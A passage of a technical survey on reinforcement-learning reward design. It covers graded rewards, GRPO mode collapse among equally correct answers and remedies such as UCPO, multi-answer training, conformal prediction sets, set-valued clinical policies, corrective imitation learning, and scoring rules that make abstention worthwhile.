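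A reward model trained on bands can still give two "good" answers different scores, so a developer who wants to treat them alike has to convert the scores into rewards. The table compares three ways of doing this at beta = 0.1. It shows how many times as likely the first answer becomes as the second if both started out equally likely.

| Reward | "Red" (6 above the cutoff) and "green" (4.5 above) | "Turquoise" (0.1 above) and "pink" (0.1 below) | "Green" (4.5 above) and "brown" (3 below) |
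|---|---|---|---|
| The score itself | 3.3 million | 7.4 | over 10^32 |
| 1 for passing, 0 for failing | 1 | 22,026 | 22,026 |
| Probability of passing | 1.1 | 1.6 | about 12,000 |

A strict pass mark keeps "red" and "green" in balance, but it makes a tiny difference at the cutoff count as much as the difference between "green" and "brown". Using the logistic model's probability that a rater would accept the answer keeps the balance without exaggerating small differences, as long as those probabilities are accurate. This seems the better choice where the boundary is vague, as with colors, but there is no reason to soften the boundary for a program that either passes its tests or doesn't.

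A single pass mark also gives a model no incentive to do better than barely pass. (If every answer in a batch passes, the model may learn nothing, which the next section takes up.) A third band can restore the incentive, but the size of the reward matters. If "acceptable" earns 1 and "good" earns 2, a good answer becomes 22,026 times as likely as an acceptable one at beta = 0.1, so the acceptable answers almost disappear. If "good" earns 1.1, it becomes only 2.7 times as likely. The developer has to choose how much more "good" earns, because the grades show that it is better than "acceptable" but not by how much.

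## Why does a model settle on one answer when all correct answers earn the same?

Models trained with verifiable rewards often settle on one correct answer, or on a few, even though every correct answer earns the same reward of 1. The reward doesn't require this narrowing or prevent it, and the usual training methods make it more likely.

The prompt "Name a primary color of light" has three correct answers: red, green and blue. Suppose a base model answers "red" 30% of the time, "green" 15%, "blue" 5% and "yellow", which is wrong, 50%. Its average reward is 0.5, the total probability of the three correct answers. Training can raise this average to 1 in several ways. The trained policy might always say "red", keep the correct answers in their original proportions (60% "red", 30% "green" and 10% "blue"), or give each correct answer a third of the time.

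Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove in general that any policy that gives only correct answers maximizes the average reward, however it divides the probability among them. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, state that every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single answer, but their proof shows only that at least one does, and the other two policies in the example score just as well. To explain the collapse, we have to look at how training reaches the maximum.

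### How GRPO favors the leader

The dominant method for training on verifiable rewards is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its R1 model. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers from the policy, often eight, and checks them. Each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

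If four of eight answers are correct, the average and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If only two are correct, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, but limits how far one update can go. Within a group, all correct answers have the same advantage.

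Lochab and colleagues describe how this equal treatment leads to collapse in four steps. Here they are for the color prompt, with groups of eight:

1. Likely answers turn up more often. An average group contains "red" 2.4 times, "green" 1.2 times and "blue" 0.4 times.
2. They get larger updates. Every copy of "red" adds its own push, so "red" gets twice the total push of "green" and six times that of "blue".
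3. The gap grows. The logarithm of the ratio between "red" and "green" rises on average by learning rate × advantage × group size × (probability of "red" − probability of "green"). With a learning rate of 0.1 and an advantage of 1, one update adds 0.12 and raises the ratio from 2 to about 2.25. The next update starts from a wider gap.
4. Rare answers stop turning up. At a probability of 5%, "blue" appears in about a third of groups. At 1% it appears in 8% of them, and at 0.1% in fewer than one in a hundred. An answer that never appears earns nothing for being correct, and it loses probability as the others gain.

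Lochab and colleagues trained a tiny model with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, so that they could watch the whole process. When the correct outputs started with probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1, the most likely one gained nearly all the probability within 300 updates in each of five runs. When all three started exactly equal, one still came to dominate in every run, but which one varied by chance. It was the first output in three runs and each of the others in one.

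Language models show a similar pattern. *ReCo* (2026) compared correct answers before and after GRPO and found that training had shifted them toward answers the base model already gave a high probability.

A group in which every answer is correct gives no signal, because every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that at least 83.2% of groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers if the model succeeds between 20% and 80% of the time. At a success rate of 90% the share falls to 57%, and at 99% to 8%. So the drift toward "red" slows as the model masters the prompt, but nothing reverses it, because eight copies of "red" and a mixture of all three colors both produce zero advantage.

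*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) explains why GRPO cancels at least part of a bonus meant to encourage unusual answers. In a group of two, each answer differs from the other by the same amount, so both get the same bonus, and subtracting the average removes it. Two different good answers therefore get zero advantage, just as two copies of one would. A bonus based on differences between pairs keeps a third of its intended weight in groups of four and three-sevenths in groups of eight. Developers can compensate by making a simple bonus larger, except in groups of two, but they can't fully repair a bonus that also depends on each answer's quality.

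*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives further evidence that the training method affects whether a model settles on one answer. Evolution strategies make random changes to a model's weights and move toward the changes that score well. Over repeated attempts, models trained this way solved a broader range of problems than models trained with GRPO on the same objective.

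### The same bias without sampling

The collapse doesn't depend on sampling. Suppose a developer has the full list of correct answers and trains the model on it directly. The developer could maximize either the logarithm of the answers' summed probability or the average of their separate log-probabilities. The three trained policies score very differently under these two objectives.

| Policy ("red", "green", "blue") | Log of the sum | Average of the logs |
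|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | minus infinity |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | −1.10 |

The log of the correct answers' total probability is the same for all three policies, as is the average reward. The average of the log probabilities is highest for the policy that spreads probability evenly across the correct answers, and maximizing it rules out any policy that gives a correct answer zero probability.

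The two objectives also differ in their first update to the answers' scores, which the model converts to probabilities. The log of the sum raises the scores of "red", "green" and "blue" in the proportions 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, so "red", already the most likely answer, rises most. The average of the logs raises them in the proportions 0.03, 0.18 and 0.28, so "blue" rises most. Both lower the score of "yellow" by the same amount.

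*Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning* (2023) proves that, in a simple model, maximizing the log of the sum is "winner-take-all", meaning that all the probability ends up on whichever correct answers were most likely at the start. In the color example, the share of the correct answers' probability that goes to "red" starts at 60% and rises to 74% when the model is right 89% of the time, and to 88% when it is right 99% of the time. Maximizing the average reward with exact updates follows the same path at a different speed, so GRPO's random sampling is needed only to break a perfect tie.

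The proof covers only a single layer of weights followed by the conversion to probabilities, as *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) points out. In a language model, different answers share most of their weights, so a push toward one can also help another. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) measured this on math problems. A push toward one correct solution mostly helped solutions that used the same method, and had little or negative effect on solutions that used other methods. This suggests that whole methods compete much as the three colors do.

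### Giving rare correct answers more weight

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), the method that Lochab and colleagues propose, aims for an even spread over the correct answers. It maximizes

log of the total correct probability − tau × divergence of the policy's correct answers from an even spread.

Apart from a constant, this blends the two supervised objectives, with a weight of 1 − tau on the log of the sum and tau on the average of the logs. Computing the average of the logs normally requires a complete list of correct answers, which nobody has for a math problem with countless possible solutions. UCPO estimates it from the correct answers in each group by giving the less likely ones more weight. Suppose a group contains "red", "green" and "blue" once each. With tau at 0.2, the value used in the main experiments, UCPO multiplies their advantages by 0.87, 0.93 and 1.20, which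 leaves the total unchanged.

In the tiny model with 20 outputs, UCPO moved almost all the probability onto the three correct outputs and kept them nearly equally likely. A more familiar remedy, a bonus for spreading probability over all outputs, also kept the correct outputs varied, but it made wrong ones more likely.

Lochab and colleagues then trained three language models on 10,000 competition math problems and tested them on five benchmarks. The table shows average pass@1 and pass@64, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

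| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

With UCPO, models solved more problems in 64 attempts (pass@64), but single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) fell by two points for the smallest model and hardly at all for the others. The largest gain, from 43% to 57% for Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME competition, is about four more problems out of 30. On each model, one of five rival methods came within a point of UCPO's pass@64, but its pass@1 was one to five points lower.

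Pass@64 is only indirect evidence of variety, because it counts a problem as solved whether one attempt succeeds or all 64 do. Lochab and colleagues also measured what share of the formulas in a correct solution appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem. The average rose from 18.2% with GRPO to 21.5% with UCPO, and on AIME problems from 15.0% to 21.8%. Some of this could be different notation for the same idea.

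More pressure toward evenness can hurt performance. With tau at 0.5, the smallest model's pass@64 on the 2024 AIME fell to 56.7%, below GRPO's 63.3%, probably because the weights on rare answers had become large and noisy. UCPO also can't help when a whole group is correct, since the total advantage it redistributes is then zero, and it gives no extra weight to an answer that never appears in a group.

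### Keeping the base model's proportions

A policy can avoid collapse without spreading its answers evenly. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) takes the base model with its wrong answers removed as the natural target, and calls it the filtered model. Sampling from the base model and discarding the wrong answers would imitate it. For the color prompt, the filtered model gives "red" 60% of the time, "green" 30% and "blue" 10%.

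Of all the policies that are always correct, the filtered model is closest to the base model. Its divergence is 0.69, compared with 0.93 for the even spread and 1.20 for always saying "red", so a KL penalty favors it. With beta at 0.1, reward minus penalty is 0.93 for the filtered model, 0.91 for the even spread and 0.88 for "red" alone. With beta at 0.001, the three differ by about 0.0005 at most, so the penalty barely distinguishes them. Some recipes omit the penalty, as Lochab and colleagues did in their experiments.

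Dymetman gives two reasons why models can collapse even with a KL penalty. One is that the model may be unable to represent the filtered model. Training then has to select among imperfect policies, and when beta is small, a slight gain in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety. One of his examples compares a policy that is right 93% of the time and nearly keeps the base model's proportions with one that is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of cases. The second policy scores higher once beta falls below about 0.064.

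He demonstrates this with a model that writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its last digit matches its first, but the model chooses each digit based only on the one before, so it has no direct access to the first digit when it chooses the last. The safest strategy is to repeat a single digit. With beta at 0.2, the trained model wrote 000, 111 or 222 in 97% of cases. With beta at 0.1, it wrote 000 in 97% of cases.

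This model could have adopted more varied policies, but the one that best covered the filtered model's answers was right only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model. A model that always writes 000 is clearly better for a user who needs a correct sequence, though Dymetman presents the result as a failure of the objective.

The other reason is the path training takes. A version of the model that could remember the first digit, and so represent the filtered model exactly, still collapsed when training started with a small beta. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate beta greatly reduced the collapse.

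In simpler settings the penalty can be enough to preserve more than one answer. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, trained a small policy to choose among 100 actions, with rewards in two separate regions. GRPO kept both regions at every positive penalty weight (beta) they tried. Self-distillation, which trains a model to imitate the version of itself that has seen one of its own correct answers, ended up in one region whatever the beta. Its objective causes this by giving more support to answers that resemble the sampled example than to equally correct answers that don't.

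Methods can also earn different average rewards when all correct answers earn the same, because some methods succeed more often. Suppose a model uses algebra and geometry equally often before training, and algebra solves a kind of problem 90% of the time and geometry 60%. If training can remove the failed attempts within each method, then at beta = 0.1 the ideal policy uses algebra only about 1.5 times as often as geometry. If training can only shift probability between whole methods, the ideal policy uses algebra 20 times as often. Huang and colleagues prove that, in this second case, the policy concentrates almost completely on one method when the gap in success is large enough relative to beta, even with a KL penalty.

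They also found that accuracy itself can drop abruptly late in training, with or without a penalty. Their remedy, Mesh Learning, has another model suggest several methods for each problem, samples a group of answers for each method, and keeps any one method from outgrowing the others. It improved accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points over the approaches they compared it with.

Other researchers have changed the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which leads to an even spread of probability across outcomes with equal rewards. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) trains models toward the filtered model using other measures of divergence, some of which penalize missing answers more heavily. According to Dymetman, a coauthor, the measures that protect coverage give more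 variety but lower precision.

### What counts as collapse?

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) defines correct-solution mode collapse as occurring when training concentrates a model's valid solutions on substantially fewer distinct strategies and suppresses some that the original model used with more than negligible probability. This definition excludes losses of variety that come from moving probability from wrong answers to right ones, settling on standard wording for the same strategy, or dropping solutions that reach the right result by bad reasoning.

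They measure the spread with an effective number of strategies, which is e raised to the entropy of the distribution over valid strategies. If each color counts as a strategy, the effective number is 3 for the even spread, 2.45 for the filtered model and 1 for a model that always says "red". It is also 2.45 for the base model, because the measure depends only on the proportions among correct answers.

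Yu and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using GRPO and five related methods. All the trained models lost some strategies, but none came close to the tiny model's total collapse. The 3-billion-parameter models kept 84% to 99.9% of their effective number of strategies (94% with GRPO), and the 7-billion-parameter models kept 86% to 96% (90% with GRPO). There was one run per method, and each run made a single pass over 8,000 problems, so longer training could well cause larger losses.

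GRPO raised the larger model's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 36.0% to 71.8%, while its pass@64 fell only from 94.8% to 93.0%. Among the trained models, those that kept more strategies tended to have a higher pass@64, but the evidence is weak because there were only five or six methods at each model size.

### Is an even spread the right target?

Lochab and colleagues defend the even spread as protection against a correct answer becoming unacceptable. If one of the three colors stops being acceptable and we don't know which, then in the worst case the even policy is still right two-thirds of the time, the filtered model is right 40% of the time, and the policy that always says "red" is never right. But they treat every correct answer as equally likely to become unacceptable and equally good if it doesn't.

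Correct answers often differ in clarity or length. Suppose a problem has three correct solutions of 100, 200 and 1,000 words, and the base model uses them in the proportions 60:30:10. Keeping those proportions gives an average length of 220 words, while an even spread gives 433. Rare solutions may also be flawed. As Yu and colleagues stress, the automatic check covers only the final answer, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound proof. An even spread would make such a guess as common as the proof, whereas the filtered model would keep it as rare, relative to the proof, as it was in the base model.

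An even spread also depends on what counts as a separate answer. If "Red", "It's red" and "The answer is red" count separately, while "green" has only one wording, an even spread over wordings favors red by three to one. In their theory, Lochab and colleagues group solutions by strategy, but UCPO's weights depend on the probability of each written solution. If one of four correct solutions in a group is far less likely than the rest, then with tau at 0.2 it gets 1.6 times the usual advantage and the others get 0.8 times. The unlikely solution gets this larger advantage whether it uses a new method or is just a rambling version of the old one.

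There is no special reason to preserve the base model's proportions either. They partly reflect how often an answer appears on the internet, which may have little to do with its quality. If developers know which correct answers are clearer or cheaper, they can reward those answers more, for example by grading "good" slightly higher than "acceptable". If they don't know, the filtered model seems a sensible default. The even spread suits cases like the three colors, where the answers are short, easy to tell apart and equally good.

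Many users need only one reliable answer, and a model that always says "red" serves them as well as any other. Variety helps if users can check the answers and try again, or if conditions change. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained models to find paths through graphs that had both short and long routes to the goal. The self-distilled models came to rely on the easy routes and failed completely on test graphs where some of the routes were broken.

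Even when one answer is enough, collapse is a poor way to choose it. The model usually settles on the answer that the base model happened to favor, and nobody has checked that this answer is the clearest or the quickest to produce. A developer who wants consistency can train a varied model and have it give its most probable answer every time. Restoring variety to a collapsed model is much harder, because a model that has stopped saying "blue" will rarely produce it for training to reward.

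## How can a model be trained to offer a set of answers or actions?

Single-answer training narrows the answers a model gives, but a model that always answers "red" may still know the other colors. A developer can train it to write several different answers in each reply. The narrowing then does less harm, because the model has to name colors other than "red".

### Rewarding a list

In Puri and colleagues' Multi-Answer reinforcement learning, the model reasons once and then writes exactly K different answers. Each answer in the correct set earns 1 point, but a list with a repeated answer earns nothing. For the rainbow prompt with K = 3, "red, green, violet" earns 3, "red, green, brown" earns 2 and "red, red, green" earns 0.

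Ordinary training with a verifiable reward is the special case where K is 1 and only one answer is correct. If K is 3 and only one answer is correct, the list earns 1 point if it contains that answer. This is a form of pass@3 in which the three attempts appear in one reply instead of three separate samples.

In a second version, the model also gives each answer a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the reward is

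number of correct answers − average of (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For example, one patient in the diagnosis data was coughing up blood and had chest pain and a fever. The trained model answered pulmonary embolism (0.45), pneumonia (0.35) and tuberculosis (0.20). The answer key has nine plausible conditions, including the last two but not the first. The penalty is the average of 0.45², 0.65² and 0.80², or 0.42, so the reward is 1.58. The model can minimize its expected penalty by stating each answer's true chance of being correct.

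Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to write lists of three answers. They used the medical cases and incomplete-information questions described in the first section, along with the MBPP programming problems. For comparison, they also trained Qwen3-8B to give single answers, then sampled that version three times and, separately, asked it for a list. The table shows results for the versions without a confidence reward.

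| Measure | Single answers, three samples | Single-answer model asked for a list | Model trained on lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: share of answers on the key | 62% | 67% | 79% |
| Diagnosis: first-answer accuracy | 50% | 42% | 42% |
| Diagnosis: tokens for three answers | 1,191 | 695 | 677 |
| Incomplete information: lists with the right answer | not comparable | 23% | 27% |
| Incomplete information: first-answer accuracy | 19% | 17% | 19% |
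| Coding: correct programs out of three | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| Coding: first-answer accuracy | 29% | 35% | 49% |

(For single answers, "first-answer accuracy" refers to one of the three samples, picked at random.)

On diagnosis, coverage rose from 62% to 79%, but first-answer accuracy fell from 50% to 42%. The list format probably caused the fall, because the single-answer model's accuracy dropped just as much when it was asked for a list. Training on lists added 12 points of coverage without lowering first-answer accuracy further. The comparison with separate samples understates the gain in variety, since three samples of "pneumonia" count as three correct answers. When Puri and colleagues collected 30 answers per patient from each model, the single-answer model gave about four different diagnoses and the list-trained model about eight.

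The 42% first-answer accuracy probably uses a stricter standard than being on the key, such as matching one particular diagnosis. If it were the share of first answers on the key, the second and third answers would have to be on it about 98% of the time to bring the average up to 79%, which is unlikely. If the standard is stricter, the list-trained model got worse at putting the main diagnosis first, but its first answers may still have been plausible.

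On coding, the list-trained model did better on both measures, but the single-answer model was a weak baseline. Yamashita and colleagues' model, with half as many parameters, passed 62% of MBPP problems before any training, though the test conditions may have differed. The count of different programs also overstates variety, because it treats any difference in code structure as a new answer. In one list of three programs, two used the same method, converting both numbers to text and comparing the lengths.

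### When the list is too long

A model trained with a fixed K has to give K answers even when fewer are acceptable. Asked for the capital of France with K = 3, it has to add two wrong cities to "Paris". Puri and colleagues also trained models on the medical cases with K from 2 to 5. As K increased, the share of the models' answers that were in the answer key fell from 78% to 62%. The average number of correct diagnoses per list rose from 1.6 to 3.1, but the number of wrong ones also rose, from 0.4 to 1.9.

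Confidences can help the reader of such a list, who can ignore an answer marked 0. On the medical cases, the confidences estimated the chance that a list contained at least one correct answer well, with an average error of 0.02. On the incomplete-information questions, the error was 0.44. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, as if one of its three answers had to be right, but fewer than 30% of the lists contained the right answer.

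A developer could instead let the number of answers vary and penalize wrong ones. If a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost half a point, adding an answer would raise the expected score only if that answer had more than a one-in-three chance of being correct.

Another approach, set reinforcement learning, keeps the answers in separate replies but rewards them together. *Poly-EPO* (2026) describes the basic version, in which all the sampled answers in a set share one reward. This suits goals that no single answer can meet, such as variety. *SPIRAL* (2026) credits each answer with the average reward of the sets that include it. Suppose a model answers "red" three times and "green" once, and the reward for any pair is the number of different correct colors in it. Pairs with "green" earn 2 and the others earn 1, for an average of 1.5. "Green" is credited with 2 and each "red" with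 1.33, so training makes "green" more likely and "red" less likely. The actual reward in *SPIRAL* is based on how useful a set is to a later step that combines the candidates into one answer.

### Choosing the size of a set with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that lets the size of the set vary and guarantees how often it contains the true answer. It works with any model that scores candidate answers, but it needs some calibration examples, which are cases with known answers that the model didn't train on. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the procedure. Here it is for nine patients and a target of 80%:

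1. For each patient, subtract the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis from 1. A high score means that the model did badly. Suppose the scores, in order, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
2. Multiply the number of patients plus one by the target, and round up. This gives 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70.
3. For a new patient, include every diagnosis that scores 0.70 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%.

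Suppose the set includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives appendicitis 50%, a kidney stone 35% and food poisoning 15%, the set contains appendicitis and a kidney stone. If it gives appendicitis 95%, the set contains only appendicitis. If no diagnosis reaches 30%, the set is empty, which a developer could treat as a reason for the model to decline to answer.

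If the new patient comes from the same population as the other nine, their score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It falls in the first eight places 80% of the time, and whenever it does, the set contains the true diagnosis. This guarantee holds even for a bad model, but a bad model needs large sets to reach the target.

The 80% is an average over patients, so it may not hold for every group. If three-quarters of patients have easy cases and their sets contain the true diagnosis 95% of the time, the average is still 80% even if the other patients' sets contain it only 35% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple procedure tends to fall below the target for hard groups. They describe a variant that adds answers in order, starting with the most likely, until their total probability passes a calibrated threshold.

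The guarantee also allows unacceptable answers in the set. A set that lists every known disease would meet it, because the set always contains the true one. Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives*, point out that conformal sets can contain many wrong candidates. Their method lets the user limit the number of wrong candidates, then includes as many true answers as it can within that limit.

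When several answers are correct, calibrating against only one of them makes the sets needlessly large. Suppose the answer key for the rainbow prompt says "green", and a model gives "green" 15% and "red" 60%. The score is 0.85 if only "green" counts but 0.40 if "red" counts too, and lower calibration scores lead to smaller sets. Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2020) count any correct answer during calibration in *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission*, and the guarantee becomes that the set contains at least one correct answer. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) reports smaller sets when different wordings of the same answer count as correct.

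More recent work applies the method inside language models. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to turn a classifier's raw scores into sets of labels. One label means a confident prediction, several mean uncertainty, and none means the case is too unusual to classify. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) builds sets of possible next tokens. The guarantee covers only the word the writer used, even when many others could follow, as with "The sky is".

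Conformal prediction could also shorten the lists from Multi-Answer training by calibrating a cutoff on the model's confidences. But a cutoff can't recover an answer that isn't on the list, so when only 27% of lists contain the right answer, reaching a target of 80% would require longer lists or a better model.

### Letting a person choose among good actions

Sets are also useful when a system advises a person who makes the final decision. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) note in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* that medical systems often learn from a single reward, the patient's survival. Two doses may be about equally good for survival but have different side effects, so the paper proposes that the system offer both and let the doctor or patient choose.

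In reinforcement learning, an action's value is the total reward one can expect after taking it. Later rewards usually count for less, because each is multiplied by a discount factor for every step of delay. A set-valued policy gives a set of allowed actions for each situation, or state. The obvious way to build one is to allow every action whose value is within, say, 5% of the best.

That rule fails over a series of decisions, because the usual calculation of an action's value assumes that every later choice will be the best one. Suppose a treatment has ten steps, and at each step the second-best option lowers the patient's chance of recovery by 5% of what it would otherwise be. Each of these options satisfies the rule on its own. But a doctor who takes the second-best option every time leaves the patient with 0.95^10, or about 60%, of the best possible chance of recovery.

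Loops can be even worse. In an example from Tang and colleagues, an agent in room 2 can leave and earn a reward of 1, or step back into room 1, which leads only back to room 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, stepping back once and then leaving is worth 0.81, so a margin of 20% allows stepping back. But an agent that steps back every time never leaves and earns nothing.

Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, deal with this by assuming that the person always picks the worst allowed action. The value of a state is then

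the lowest value of any allowed action, with later states valued in the same way.

Milani Fard and Pineau require this worst-case value to stay within the margin of the best possible value in every state. In the ten-step treatment, a margin of 5% allows the second-best option at only one step, since using it twice leaves 0.95², or about 90%, of the best possible value. A plan that allows it at either step 3 or step 7 stays within the margin, but a plan that allows it at both does not. They therefore search for the plan that offers the most options in total.

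Their search becomes slow for large problems. A shortcut is to assume that later choices will use up the whole margin, and to allow an action only if the result is still good enough. But if all the reward comes at the end, as with survival, this leaves no room for a loss now, so only actions as good as the best one qualify. Tang and colleagues instead have the system learn worst-case values from experience and update its sets as it goes. They prove that this works if no state can recur and no reward is negative. In the two-room example, their method can't settle on an answer, because stepping back looks good enough to allow when it isn't allowed, but its worst-case value drops to zero once it is.

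Tang and colleagues also derive a limit on the total loss when every allowed action is within a fixed amount of the best. If each choice costs at most m and the discount factor is g, the total loss is at most

m + g × m + g² × m + … = m / (1 − g).

With g at 0.99, the total loss can reach 100 times the margin at a single step. They prefer a percentage margin for medical use, because a fixed one treats healthy and sick patients alike. Losing 5 percentage points matters much more to a patient with a 10% chance of survival than to one with a 95% chance.

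### Do the sets help?

Milani Fard and Pineau tested their method on data from a trial of depression treatments with over 4,000 patients. For patients with the mildest symptoms at the second stage of treatment, the system suggested one treatment at a margin of 1%, two at 1.5% and four at 2%. They proposed giving doctors the whole table of suggestions at different margins, so that doctors can choose a larger margin when they want to rely more on their own judgment and less on the system.

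Tang and colleagues used hospital records of 20,940 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system chose among 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. At a margin of 5%, half of the patient states had more than one suggested treatment. Following these suggestions was estimated to be about 3% less valuable than always taking the system's best option by one statistical method, and about 8% less by another. But both estimates assume the choices are spread over the suggested treatments, so they don't measure the worst case. The proof doesn't cover this task, because patients can return to an earlier state and deaths have a negative reward.

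The system also often rated the highest doses as nearly equivalent to no treatment, a result that calls for caution. Tang and colleagues suggest that some patients were so ill that the choice made little difference. The pattern could also come from the records, since doctors give the highest doses mostly to the sickest patients.

Experiments with games show more directly whether people choose well from a set. Milani Fard and Pineau asked people to find Wikipedia pages containing a target word, with ten clicks each. For the word "marriage", a computer found 1.88 pages on average, people alone found 1.94, and people who saw the computer's suggestions found 2.63. Suggestions also clearly helped with two other words, but not with a fourth, where the computer did much worse than people.

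Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people fight simulated wildfires by choosing which burning square to put out. An AI system scored the squares, and players could choose only among those within a set margin of the best score. Straitouri and colleagues tried many margins and measured how well people did with each. At the best margin, players did about 30% better than people without help and 2.3% better than the AI alone. Setting the margin this way takes account of how people actually choose, but it doesn't protect against someone who chooses badly. The experiment also covered only one simple game, where the AI was already much better than unaided players.

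### Learning a set of actions from corrections

A robot can learn which actions are acceptable from a person who corrects its mistakes. In standard imitation learning, the robot treats the person's action as the exact target, so it also copies any error in the correction. If the robot instead learns only that the person's action was better than its own, it can't tell which other actions are acceptable. *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method between these two, called CLIC, which uses each correction to define a region of acceptable actions.

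In one version, the region is a ball centered on the teacher's action, and its radius is a chosen fraction of the distance to the robot's action. Suppose a robot arm moves at 2 centimeters per second, the teacher corrects it to 10, and the fraction is one half. The distance is 8, so the region runs from 6 to 14. Later the robot tries 13 and the teacher corrects it to 7, which gives a region from 4 to 10. The teacher gave two different speeds, but any speed from 6 to 10 satisfies both corrections.

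Another version handles corrections that give only a direction, such as "faster". Its region is a cone of actions that opens in that direction, without fixing how far to move.

Training raises the total probability of actions inside the region and takes their relative probabilities from the robot's current policy, much as the filtered model in the previous section keeps the base model's proportions among correct answers. Li and colleagues prefer this to spreading probability evenly across the region because a region from one correction may still contain bad actions. Taking the overlap of regions makes sense only when the good actions lie close together. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the regions from corrections toward each side may not overlap, so the policy has to represent both.

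The table shows average success rates on four simulated tasks with a programmed teacher. Diffusion Policy is a leading method that treats each correction as an exact target.

| Method | Accurate corrections | Noisy corrections | Direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 96% | 34% | 2% |
| CLIC with balls | 97% | 93% | 0% |
| CLIC with cones | 95% | 91% | 93% |

A method that learned only from pairwise comparisons succeeded 44% of the time on one task with accurate corrections and never on the other three. This is evidence that comparisons alone can provide too little information when a robot can choose from a continuous range of actions, though Li and colleagues tested only one such method with this kind of policy. Simpler policies that always choose actions close to a single central action are less affected, because moving the central action toward the better one also moves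 the actions around it.

The advantage under noise depends partly on the kind of noise. In these tests, larger corrections contained larger errors, and CLIC's balls also grow with the size of the correction. A tired teacher might make large errors even in small corrections, and the ball could then miss every good action. The balls also fail on direction-only corrections because each one moves the robot's action only slightly, so the ball is tiny and usually contains no good action.

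## When should declining to answer count as acceptable?

Declining to answer is acceptable when the risk of harm from a wrong answer outweighs the likely benefit of a right one. Most benchmarks don't account for that harm. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. If a model has a 1% chance of guessing a stranger's birthday correctly, it scores 0.01 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining.

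Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Since developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, the grading encourages bluffing. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has an AI judge grade replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 to a fair one with factual errors, so a bluff can still score higher than "I don't know".

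### A price for mistakes

A grader can make abstention worthwhile by charging for mistakes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is at least 0 and below 1. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is above zero when p × (1 − t) is greater than (1 − p) × t, which simplifies to p > t. So a model should answer only if its chance of being right, p, exceeds t. A mistake loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. The 2025 paper mistakenly lists 2 points for t = 0.75. At that threshold, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. When t is 0, the score is plain accuracy.

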